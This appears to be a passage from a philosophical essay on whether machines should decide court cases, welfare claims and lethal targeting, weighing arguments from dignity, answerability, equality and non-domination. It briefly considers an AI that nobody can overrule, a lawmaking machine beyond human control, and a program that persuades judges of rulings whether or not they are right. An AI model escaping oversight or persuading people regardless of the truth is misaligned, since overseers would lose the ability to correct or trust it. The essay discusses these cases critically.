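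Susienka's reason is pro tanto, meaning that it can be outweighed, and she accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let public deliberation decide which. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, and mentions those who have suffered from biased courts. Allowing that choice fits the claim about the defendant better than the claim about the judge, because a defendant can waive his own right to recognition, if he has one, but not the dignity of the people who would otherwise have decided his case.

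### The price of a hearing

American lawyers argued over a version of this question long before computers could decide cases. In 1972 the Social Security Administration concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge, a disabled man in Virginia, was no longer entitled to benefits. He could respond in writing and have a hearing later, with back payments if he won. Eldridge wanted the hearing before the payments stopped, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to that.

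The Court told judges to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. The Court did not turn these into a formula, but lawyers often do. On that reading, the state owes someone an additional procedure when

errors prevented per case × harm done by each error > cost of the procedure per case.

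Suppose earlier hearings would prevent 20 wrongful terminations in every 1,000 cases, and each wrongful termination causes $8,000 of harm. A hearing is then worth 0.02 × $8,000, or $160, and the state owes people one only if it costs less than that. Now suppose a program makes no more errors than a human hearing officer would. A human hearing then prevents no additional errors, so its value is zero and any cost is too high. A court that applied the test this way would never require a human decision-maker where a program did as well.

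The harm can also be hard to see in such a calculation. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, criticised the test in the year of the decision for asking how procedures affect accuracy and cost while neglecting other values. He later developed what he called a dignitary theory of due process, which holds that a procedure's legitimacy depends partly on how it treats the people who go through it, apart from the result. Under this theory, officials who decide about a man without hearing from him or giving him reasons he can follow treat him as an object of administration, even if they are right. Mashaw's values included participation, equality, privacy, and rules that people could understand and predict.

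American law partly recognizes this idea. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago pupils had been suspended without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that even if both deserved their suspensions, the school had violated their rights and owed them nominal damages of up to one dollar. This is close to an equal-results case, because a hearing would then have led to the same suspensions. The dollar is a conventional token and does not measure how serious the wrong was, but pupils who could prove no other injury would get nothing more.

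The dignitary theory supports human judges less than it may appear to. Mashaw developed it when the only alternative to a hearing before an official was no hearing, or a brief file review by another official. A program that invited Eldridge to tell his story, asked sensible questions and explained the decision in plain English would provide much of what Mashaw wanted, and perhaps more than a rushed official would. Anyone who argues that something would still be missing needs a further claim, such as Susienka's that only a person can give recognition. Mashaw's own work supports both sides. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the disability programme, he defended the ideal of a bureaucracy that decides huge numbers of claims accurately and cheaply.

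### The dignity of the judge

Alejandro Tamez and John Symons, philosophers at the University of Kansas, are more concerned about the standing of judges. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), they argue that technology can raise or lower the dignity of a role but does not affect people's intrinsic dignity. People can still use technology in ways that fail to honour that intrinsic dignity. Tamez and Symons imagine a stranger spitting near the feet of an appeal judge on her way to lunch. He has insulted her as a person but not as a judge, because he does not know who she is and she is not acting as a judge at the time. The dignity of her office depends on public recognition and on her doing the job well.

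Much of that job is interpreting the law and giving reasons. Tamez and Symons fear that if a program does the interpreting, judges will become overseers of its output and lose the skills that earned them respect. They want explainable systems and training for judges, and they want judges to keep giving the reasons.

Litigants have only an indirect interest in the standing of judges. A tenant who gets a correct decision is not wronged if judges lose standing, just as bank customers are not wronged if bank managers do. It matters to her if people stop obeying courts they no longer respect, but that is a concern about results. Tamez and Symons concede that it may sometimes be good for a role to lose dignity.

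### Death by machine

Philosophers and lawyers have debated dignity longest and most bitterly in the case of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, describes these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that users are unlikely to know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

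The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and many campaigners have argued for a ban on autonomous weapons on the ground that machines cannot do this. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that if engineers build a machine that people consider capable of making the distinction, the argument becomes a case for accepting it. They advise campaigners to put dignity first.

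The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the best-known version of the dignity argument. By Sharkey's account, he thought that nobody should use autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even if the weapons complied with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He argued that a machine reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", who has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns added that the people in whose name the machine kills lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Susienka later made a similar claim about people who hand decisions over.

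The philosopher Peter Asaro based a similar conclusion on the nature of law. Under ICRC guidelines, as Sharkey explains, soldiers may target a civilian only if the civilian's actions reach a certain threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and are designed to support one side against the other. Deciding whether a farmer carrying a sack past a checkpoint at night meets these conditions requires interpretation. Asaro argued that the laws of war therefore presuppose human agents, and he proposed the principle that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgment. The difficulty of interpretation is partly an objection to machines' competence, and a sufficiently good machine would overcome that objection. Asaro's principle would still forbid such a machine to kill, but it would need a justification other than the machine's competence.

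### Missiles, landmines and hateful soldiers

In *Robots and respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) starts from Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, anything people intentionally do to others must be aimed at them as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy but would spare a medic is responding to who each of them is and what each is doing. When a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to stand in this relation to the person who dies.

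Sparrow then raises a strong objection to his own argument. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it may be better regarded as a tool that an officer uses to kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away very probably does not know who is there. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the people who use these weapons can respect their victims as persons, so can an officer who launches a robot. One could reply that using missiles and landmines is disrespectful too, and Sparrow notes that many people feel uneasy about them, but then the robot is no longer a special case.

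Sparrow answers that some forms of disrespect depend on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Surveys had found strong hostility to robots that kill. Sparrow takes this as evidence that, in our societies, sending a robot to kill people means treating them "like vermin". He concedes that a case based on convention is much weaker than opponents of the weapons would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

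This argument could also stop applying. If armies used such weapons for twenty years, people might come to feel about them as they do about missiles, and the insult would fade. A treaty might prevent this by preserving the convention that being killed by such a weapon is an insult, which is perhaps the best argument for adopting one early. The same reasoning would apply to courts. If nearly everyone regarded being sentenced by a machine as an insult, a government that sentenced people this way would be insulting them, whatever its intentions.

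The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thought that opponents of autonomous weapons were applying the concept of dignity too broadly. According to Sharkey, he wanted to reserve human dignity for individuals and a short list of basic rights, including rights against severe humiliation, against extreme suffering, and against being used merely as a means. Autonomous weapons can violate these rights, because civilians who live under machines that might strike at any time, for reasons they cannot discover, may suffer extreme dread. But remotely piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread, and Birnbacher did not accept that being killed by a machine's decision was demeaning in itself.

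Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons violate human dignity but does not agree that they are unique in this way. She finds no agreed meaning of dignity that would settle whether it is violated by all killing in war, by every weapon that causes extreme suffering, or only by autonomous weapons. She would use dignity only alongside other objections, and was most convinced by the objection that machines cannot understand what people on a battlefield are doing. Rosert and Sauer advise the reverse. Her choice is sound as long as machines lack this understanding, and in 2018 she expected them to lack it for a long time.

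Human soldiers raise a further difficulty for the dignity argument. Sparrow considers civilians who would rather face robots than "poorly trained and/or racist heavily-armed 19-year-olds". He replies that their preference isn't real consent, because an army has forced the choice on them. That answers the appeal to consent, but a soldier who shoots villagers because he despises their ethnic group still shows them far less respect than a machine with no attitude to them. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the soldier was capable of respect and that others can condemn him for failing to show it. This gives armies a reason to train and discipline their soldiers, but it doesn't show that the villagers died with more dignity than if a machine had killed them.

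The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), by the researcher Pop, examines whether the argument could rest on rank instead. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has described modern dignity as a noble's rank extended to everyone. According to Sharkey, Pop suggests that being killed by a lesser entity might violate dignity in this sense, but notes that opponents of autonomous weapons do not argue this way.

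### Whether killing requires risk

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, considered the ethics of killing from the killer's side. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who have committed no crime and may have had no choice about fighting. Kahn explains this permission by the risk each side poses to the other. In a passage reproduced in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), he writes that, figuratively, "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". On his account, each side defends itself against people who threaten it, so neither side's soldiers are murderers.

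If one side can kill without any danger to itself, the explanation fails. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Kahn's essay *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* concludes that without mutual risk, warfare must become policing, which has different rules. Police officers may not kill a man merely because he wears a uniform. They need evidence about what he has done or is about to do, and they must usually try to arrest him. An army of robots would permanently allow its owner to kill without risk, so on Kahn's view the owner could use it only under something like police rules.

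One reply is that the laws of war have never required a fair fight. They permit snipers, ambushes and artillery, and a soldier whose new armour makes him invulnerable does not lose the right to fire at people attacking his town. The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers gain a right to kill by risking their lives. He argues that those who fight for an unjust cause gain no such right, just as an armed robber gains no right to shoot a guard who shoots back. On this view, permission to kill depends mainly on who is in the right. Kahn could answer that soldiers seldom know this, and that a rule covering both sides restrains them all. That would be a good practical reason for the rule, but it depends on the rule's results.

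Another reply is that risk has little to do with autonomy, because a drone pilot in Nevada is as safe as the owner of an autonomous robot. Sparrow makes this point about Kahn's related worry that riskless intervention values the intervening country's soldiers above the people it claims to rescue. And if both sides sent only machines against each other's machines, there would be no killing to license.

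Kahn's argument also supports the role-reversal argument less than their resemblance suggests. Courts are like policing in that a judge faces no danger from the defendant, and proof of guilt permits the punishment. A machine might assess that proof well.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. At a week-long conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News'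 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a draft at about two in the morning still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, after Russian objections, those words were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". No international treaty therefore specifically prohibits a machine from deciding to kill a person, though the general laws of war apply to anyone who uses such a machine. The outcome is poor evidence about the moral argument, since any single government could block a text and those with the most advanced weapons had obvious reasons to do so.

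### Whether dignity is a reason of its own

Much of Susienka's case overlaps with Tasioulas's. Both writers want a person to endorse the decision as right for this defendant and take responsibility for it. If dignity required only that, it would be the same as answerability.

Dignity, unlike answerability, can be a reason for a human to decide even when the person affected is owed no explanation. Suppose a man without family or friends is permanently unconscious, and a hospital has to decide whether to stop treating him. He cannot ask for reasons or understand any. A doctor and a program would both correctly decide to stop. Many people would be uneasy if the program decided, a machine switched off the ventilator, and no human being ever thought about him. Respect for him as a person explains this unease. The hospital may also owe the public an account of its methods, but the unease is about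 the man. Similarly, in war a soldier owes no explanation to the enemy he shoots but may still owe him some respect.

Dignity therefore adds a reason, and it protects even people who cannot take part in an exchange of reasons. It is less clear whether this is a reason for a human being to decide. Even if a program had made the decision, a nurse could learn the man's name and history and sit with him as he died, and this would do much to recognise him. Susienka would object that nobody had endorsed the decision, and that the nurse was only present while others carried it out. But the demand that someone also take responsibility for the decision is the one that dignity shares with answerability. Dignity by itself supports human attention to people when the most is at stake for them. Establishing a right to a human decision also requires either answerability or a further claim about who may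 hold power over whom.

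## Whether rule by a machine makes anyone an inferior

Aristotle thought that free and equal people should take turns ruling one another. In the *Politics* he defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging and in holding office, and he counts ruling and being ruled in turn as one mark of freedom. Athens largely put this into practice. Each year the city drew 6,000 jurors by lot from its male citizens over thirty, and nobody could sit on its council of 500 more than twice. A man on trial could reasonably expect to be a juror some day.

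Rotation does something that role-reversibility does not. A career judge in a modern court could have been the defendant, had a few facts been different. But she may sit for thirty years, while a man who comes before her three times never judges anybody. They could have changed places and never do, so her power over him is as unequal at the end of their lives as it was at the start. Two Athenians who each served on juries for a few years ended up roughly level. (The city's women, slaves and resident foreigners never had a turn, and Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature.)

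No large modern state has its citizens take turns as judges. Anyone who thinks citizens should be equals therefore has to explain how a judge can hold power over other citizens for decades without making them her inferiors. Elizabeth Anderson, Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff have developed theories that bear on this, mostly to explain the value of democracy. They were writing about human officials, and their theories give different answers when the official is a machine.

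### Equality as a relation

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, criticised philosophers who understood equality as giving everyone equal shares of something, such as income or good luck. She pointed out that the movements against slavery, caste and aristocracy objected to relations in which some people stood above others. In her view, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and both take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other.

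To show why equal shares are not enough, Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that posts cheques to untalented people, with a letter explaining that productive people will make up for what the recipients lack. The recipients have more money but have been insulted. She argues that keeping the letter secret would not help, because the scheme would still rest on principles that treat them as inferiors.

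If a program ran the board, it would pay promptly and nobody would sneer, but Anderson's objection would be just as strong, because it concerns the principles, which citizens would have chosen. If the principles were respectful, a program could apply them without putting anyone down. It might even do better than an official. Anderson says that nobody should have to grovel to get what they are owed, and a claimant is less likely to grovel to an online form than to an official.

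Her theory is much harder to reconcile with a machine that makes the laws. She understands democracy as collective self-determination through open discussion, in which everyone may take part and the others must listen respectfully and respond. Even if a machine consulted every citizen before writing a statute and answered every letter, the citizens would be talking to the machine and would no longer have to listen to one another.

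### Nobody's inferior

Kolodny (2024) thinks many justifications of democracy overlook the simple idea that it helps to put citizens into relations of equality. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he differs from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson by denying that the case for democracy is that it realises a kind of self-government. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the rule of law and the objections to paternalism and corruption also depend on people's claims not to be anyone's inferior.

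Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, sets out Kolodny's theory in order to criticise it. On this theory, a person can be someone's inferior by being under their power, by having less power over third parties than they do, or by receiving less regard without good reason. These inequalities matter little if they are brief, confined to a few matters or easy to escape. The state's power is none of these, and Pettit quotes Kolodny's remark that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". A defendant may therefore complain about being inferior to the particular person who judges him.

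Kolodny thinks certain conditions can remove the complaint. Impersonal reasons must justify the judge's power, and she must use it only to serve those reasons. Her decisions must apply to herself as well as to others. Citizens must have equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power, and officials must answer to citizens for how they use it. The requirement that the judge's decisions apply to herself resembles reciprocal vulnerability, but here it is one of several safeguards. Together, these safeguards are supposed to remove the complaint against a career judge, as rotation did for an Athenian juror.

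Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superior. He calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body, and it seems equally odd to rank one below a piece of software. This yields an argument against human judges:

1. What is wrong with being under a judge's power is that it makes the defendant another person's inferior.
2. Only a person can be someone's superior.
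3. A machine is not a person.
4. A machine that judges a defendant therefore does not make him its inferior, whereas a human judge may.

The argument is easiest to see outside the courts, as when a housing officer has two flats to allocate and nine families want them. The families laugh at his jokes, send presents to his children and stop complaining about the broken lift. He may be scrupulously fair, but they know his opinion of them matters. If a program allocated the flats by published criteria, nobody would need to flatter it, and no neighbour would gain standing by making the decision.

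A human official who meets Kolodny's conditions doesn't make anyone an inferior either, so the machine loses this advantage. In practice, an appeal judge who publishes her reasons comes fairly close to meeting them, while an officer whose decisions nobody checks does not. The case for the machine is therefore strongest in the minor offices where officials have the most discretion and the least supervision, which is also where governments find automation most attractive.

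Whether the third premise holds depends on what machines become. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept a robot judge once robots could stand trial and suffer punishment. The features that qualified such a robot to judge might well also make it a person, and on Kolodny's view it could then subordinate people as their superior.

The second premise is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about why inferiority is bad. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, questions whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves, and Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, finds that social equality is still hard even to define. If the harm lay in the fear and gratitude of people who depend on someone's goodwill, a program could cause it too. According to Pettit, Kolodny suggests that our distaste for inferiority descends from the pecking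 orders of other social animals. That would explain why the premise is restricted to persons, since a hen does not compete for rank with the automatic feeder that controls its food.

### An umpire among equals

Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, starts from friendship and marriage. Spouses who are equals care equally about each other's interests and have equal rights. They also have roughly equal power over their life together, which he calls nonsubjection. In one example, a couple want to lead a Christian marriage, and one of them is a church deacon who knows far more about what that requires. Their decisions would be better if the deacon made the important ones, but they would no longer be equals in their marriage unless the other spouse had roughly equal control over other parts of their life together.

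Viehoff extends this to citizens, who disagree about justice but need common rules. If the strongest impose the rules they prefer, everyone else is subject to their power. Citizens can avoid this by using a procedure that gives nobody more say than anyone else and treating its outcome as binding, even when it is mistaken. He imagines a taxpayer who knows that the tax code would be slightly better if it exempted her. She could exempt herself by not paying. That might be an improvement, but she would be using a power over the common rules that her fellow citizens do not have.

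Viehoff says that people can also remain equals without voting, by taking turns, flipping coins or submitting their disagreement to an impartial third party, because equality depends on equal control over the relationship over time. Aristotle's rotation easily fits this account. So does an outside arbitrator, who has power over the people in dispute but is not a party to their relationship and so does not make either of them the other's inferior.

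Viehoff does not discuss machines, but a machine fits the role of arbitrator better than most people do. A human judge usually lives in the same country as the people she judges, pays the same taxes and has friends on one side or the other of most political questions. A program need have no such stake. The couple could even consult a program with as much theological knowledge as the deacon, and gain that knowledge without either spouse ruling the other.

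Viehoff accepts that a procedure loses its authority if it is too likely to reach bad decisions, but this limit would not rule out an accurate machine. He also treats self-rule as a value separate from equality, one that may explain why people prefer voting to arbitration. To show that people can be equals without self-rule, he points to friendships between children, which are valuable even though parents and teachers constrain them. He is right about children, but adults who learned that a machine would keep them equal as a teacher keeps a class equal might feel that he had left out what they cared about most.

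### The people behind the machine

People choose the criteria by which a program allocates flats. They select the data, write the instructions and can change the settings, which may place them above everyone else. Viehoff's taxpayer example shows how little control this requires, since an engineer who could alter one line of a tax program could exempt a single person, perhaps without anybody noticing. Several writers on algorithms are also concerned with the relations between people around a system. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, examines the social as well as the technical conditions under which data-driven decisions create injustice. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) judges the whole structure of power around algorithms by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's standards of equality, democracy and sustainability, and finds that it fails them.

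This reply defeats the simple version of the argument for machines, because the housing officer's power may still exist, held by someone the families never meet, and may even have grown. A minister who wants harsher sentences has to persuade or replace hundreds of judges, but someone who controls the sentencing software has to change it only once.

Kolodny's theory can accommodate this point. In *Replies*, an answer to his critics, he considers inferiority that arises from impersonal "material and symbolic frameworks" and describes two natural remedies. One is to give people equal influence over the frameworks. The other is to change them so that they give nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard. For a sentencing program, elected representatives could set the criteria in public, and the law could require several independent bodies to approve any change. Both measures would reduce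 the power of the people behind the program without returning sentencing to a human judge.

Suppose, though, that no one controls the machine. The founders of a state build it to write the laws, destroy the means of altering it, and die. Their descendants live under wise laws that none of them can change. Nobody stands above anyone else, so Kolodny's complaint doesn't apply, and Viehoff's nonsubjection is fully achieved. Yet the citizens have collectively lost control of their common life.

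The machine may rule the founders' descendants against their will, but democracies do that to their citizens too. The philosopher David Estlund calls the hope of showing that properly democratic arrangements avoid this a sort of Holy Grail, and he thinks it won't be found. A citizen who loses a vote on capital punishment lives under a law she rejects, as the descendants might, but unlike them she has some way of pushing back.

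### Domination without a master

The republican tradition, which began in ancient Rome and which Philip Pettit has done much to revive, offers an account of that difference. Its central example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave may do much as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. Pettit defines domination as the ability to interfere in another's choices more or less at will, whether or not one ever does. An employer who could fire a woman for her political opinions dominates her in this respect even if he lets her say what she likes.

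Freedom, on this account, is security against such power in the choices that matter most, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what to say. Pettit holds that people have enough of it when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Anderson likewise says that equals do not live at the mercy of others' wills. The dominating will can also belong to a collective body such as a state, so people can be dominated without having any individual as a master. Kolodny accepts that such a body can dominate people, though he denies that it can be anyone's superior.

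Whether a machine can dominate anyone depends on whether it is the right kind of agent. Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably brings about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He writes about people and organisations, but the definition is broad enough to cover machines. Some agents work out a new plan for whatever comes up, as a town council does when it tries to reduce dangers to the public. Others have ready-made plans for a few situations, like lifeguards with one drill for cramp and another for a dangerous current. The formula that sets English debtors' payments hardly counts as even the second kind of agent. A language model that ran a welfare office, and worked out for itself how to treat each case its instructions did not cover, would be much closer to the first kind.

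Some people want machines of exactly this sort. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Such an AI might govern very well. If nobody could overrule it, though, it would be the nearest thing to the kind master that engineers could build, since people would keep their freedoms only for as long as its reflections favoured them. (Pettit adds that an agent must be aware of its power in order to dominate. Whether a machine is aware of anything is disputed, but one that could accurately report its own powers and act on the report would be hard to exclude.)

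Kolodny objects that on the republican view everyone is always dominated, because any group of people might band together against them. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that can interfere now from the mere possibility that such an agent will appear. The distinction is useful when machines make the decisions. An engineer who can log in tonight and stop a claimant's payments, with nothing to restrain her, has power over him now, whereas a thief who would first have to steal her password does not.

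As a remedy for domination, Pettit wants citizens to control the state through a constitution, independent courts, elections and the freedom to contest its decisions. He thinks they have enough control if someone who loses from a decision, such as a woman with a new prison behind her house, has good reason to put it down to bad luck rather than anyone's hostility towards her. Kolodny suspects that citizens who could control the state could also use it to dominate individuals. Pettit replies that citizens act together only through fixed procedures. Drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but this gives them no common plan for attacking cyclists.

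By this standard, a benevolent magistrate whose decisions nobody can review dominates the people who come before her, while a program that applies public rules, and whose rulings anyone can challenge, need not dominate anybody. Republican freedom therefore does not require a human to make the first decision, but it does require that appeals from one machine to another eventually end and that citizens control whoever or whatever decides the final appeal.

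A machine that escaped all such control would take away people's freedom, but it might not make them inferiors. MacRae, a philosopher at the Jagiellonian University, argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that if domination can occur between people of equal power, it makes no sense to describe it as a denial of equal status, or as personal rule or mastery. So the founders' descendants may have a serious complaint without being anyone's inferiors.

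### What a people does for itself

The usual objections to rule by experts do not obviously apply to machines. Human experts would form a ruling class with its own interests, and any test for choosing them would probably favour people who already had advantages. A machine belongs to no class and does not gain power through a test that disadvantages other people. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) uses this difference to look for a deeper problem with epistocracy, which is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. In AI epistocracy, the ruler is an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail against this version, but that every version is flawed because it does not give a people adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful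 moral achievement.

He means a people as distinct from the individuals in it. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, after campaigns in which hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Suppose a machine had ruled Britain and issued the same law on the same day. The enslaved would have been just as free, but the British people would not have changed their minds, organised or voted for anything, and would have nothing to take credit for.

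Losing the chance of moral achievement does look like a loss when the results are equal, but it can look trivial when they are not. A machine that was better than people at moral questions might have ended slavery in 1780, and nobody could decently have told an enslaved man cutting cane in Jamaica to wait fifty years so that the British public could end it themselves. A chance of moral achievement is also a chance of moral failure, and other people often suffer for the failures. Donahue's objection is therefore most convincing as a pro tanto reason, which counts for most when a people would probably have made the right decision anyway.

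### Whether anyone has a right to rule

Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, would concede less. Arneson (1999) replied to Anderson, and in later work on democracy he argued that political power is power over other people's lives, and that nobody has a right to it except insofar as their having it leads to good results. Parents may decide for small children because the children do better that way, and enjoying being in charge gives a parent no further claim. If a machine protected people's rights and interests better than voters did, citizens who lost the vote would lose something they had no independent right to. The same reasoning applies to Donahue's argument, because a people that insists on governing badly for the sake of its own record is using its members' lives to make that record.

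This is a strong answer to anyone who claims a share in ruling. It works less well against Kolodny and Viehoff, who do not need that claim. Viehoff says expressly that the authority of democratic decisions rests on nobody having more of a say than anyone else, not on everybody having one. Someone who asks only that others should not stand above her is not asking for power over them. Arneson can still say that equal standing matters only because it makes lives go better, but he then has to explain why the kind master's slave has anything to complain about, since the slave's life may be going well.

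However, a machine can satisfy the claims that Arneson's objection doesn't apply to. If people may demand only that nobody rank above them, a well-guarded program will meet that demand, perhaps better than a judge. A machine cannot satisfy demands to take part in making the laws, in discussing them or in a people's moral achievements. But taking part in government means having some power over one's fellow citizens, which Arneson says nobody has a right to for its own sake. Pettit comes nearest to a claim that avoids Arneson's objection and that a machine cannot satisfy, because the citizen he describes wants a check on power over herself. Even her check works partly through elections, however, and those decide other people's lives as well as hers.

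### One ruling or the whole law

Not all of these arguments apply equally to court and tribunal decisions. Donahue's hardly applies, because a tribunal that correctly dismisses a disability appeal adds nothing to the nation's moral achievements, so nothing of that kind is lost if a machine dismisses it instead. A jury that defied the Fugitive Slave Act did add to those achievements. Anderson's demand for discussion among equals is mainly about how citizens make their rules. In a single case, it amounts to a respectful hearing and a proper response, which are as much matters of answerability as of equality.

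Kolodny's complaint applies most directly to individual rulings, where a particular judge has power over a particular defendant. There it gives the defendant a reason to want safeguards against the judge, but no reason to prefer the judge to a machine. Viehoff's model of an arbitrator suits two neighbours quarrelling over a fence, but it fits a criminal trial less well, because the state prosecutes in the name of all the citizens and the accused is not simply one of two equals with a dispute to settle.

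Non-domination applies both to deciding cases and to making law. Pettit says a state interferes with its citizens when it makes laws, enforces them and decides whether someone has broken them, and he notes that courts go on specifying people's basic liberties through case law. If a machine rules that a boot is a dangerous weapon and the ruling sets no precedent, the defendant needs a way to appeal. If later courts must follow the ruling, the machine has helped to make the law for everyone, and citizens need a way to change that law. A parliament could provide this by reviewing the machine's precedents every year, even if no human had heard any of the cases.

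## The case for choosing decision-makers by results alone

Arneson claims that nobody has a right to power over other people unless it produces good results, and this applies to judges as much as to voters. On this view, a judge has no right to keep judging when a better decision-maker is available, just as a surgeon has no right to keep operating when a better surgeon is available. Several legal scholars have reached similar conclusions about courts and agencies, mostly by asking what the people who depend on those institutions need.

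### A blind test for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a contest between a program and, say, ten average judges. They would all write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read them without knowing who wrote which. The program would be good enough to be a judge if it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge did. Volokh named the contest after John Henry, the folk hero who out-hammered a steam drill and died of the effort. The railway could not hire a crew of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat ordinary workers. Likewise, a program only has to match the average judge, because most litigants will never appear before the best judge in the country.

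The panel scores persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which result is correct. To count as persuaded, its members must conclude that the result is right, not merely admire the writing. Volokh thinks it would make little sense to call a judge bad at judging if it keeps convincing you that its rulings are correct.

A program that could win cases by writing briefs would need only a small addition to decide them. It would write the best opinion it could for each side, estimate which was more persuasive, and issue that one. Fact-finding needs a different test, in which contestants assess recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth. Courts would begin by having the program draft opinions for judges. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, courts would let the program decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes a reliable associate to partner.

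Judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". Volokh values the oath and the judge's sense of responsibility, but only as "means to an end", the end being fair and sound results at a reasonable cost. In his view, if tests show that a program treats rich and poor alike, an oath would add nothing. Testers can give the program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and clearing its memory in between, which they cannot do with a judge. He argues similarly that if litigants need compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges, the panel can be asked to pick out compassionate ones too. Tasioulas replies that a judge's commitment to the law has value apart from the decisions it leads to.

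The test becomes less reliable as machines become better writers, because a sufficiently skilled program might persuade one panel that the tenant should win and another that the landlord should. It could then pass by arguing well, whether or not it had picked the right winner. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of listening to advocates, but in court they usually heard both sides. It would be safer to show the panel the best opinion for each side before it chose. The fact-finding test avoids this problem because the organisers already know the answer.

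### Outcomes, bias and noise

In *Why Some People Get AI Wrong* (2025), Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, thinks much of the disagreement about AI is between process-thinkers, who want to know how a system works, and outcome-thinkers, who care about what it achieves. His examples are Noam Chomsky, who considers AI almost worthless, and Henry Kissinger, who praised it highly. In a talk reported by the British Academy, Susskind asked of low-value disputes, "Is court a service or a place?" An outcome-thinker will say it is a service, and that people with a small unpaid bill want the matter settled and do not particularly want to go to court.

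His distinction explains disputes about whether machines are intelligent better than disputes about whether human judgment has intrinsic value. Someone may accept that a program works very well, and not care how it works, but still want to be judged by a fellow citizen.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, compares the errors that people and programs make. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) he separates bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree. Suppose five years is the right sentence for a certain robbery. Judge A gives robbers like this three years and Judge B gives them seven. The average is exactly right, so the court as a whole has no bias, but every robber gets the wrong sentence. One standard way of measuring the total error is

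average squared error = bias² + noise²

For the two judges this is 0² + 2², or 4. A program that gave every such robber six years would be biased by one year but have no noise, so its error would be 1² + 0², or 1. By this measure the program is better, although it is harsher on average. If it gave everyone eight years, its error would be 9, and the noisy judges would be better.

Real judges also differ from one another on the same case. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. The blogger objected that the study left out the effect of lawyers' advocacy. The objection is fair, but advocacy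 could as easily increase the differences as reduce them, and the Harris County magistrates disagreed about similar real cases nearly half the time.

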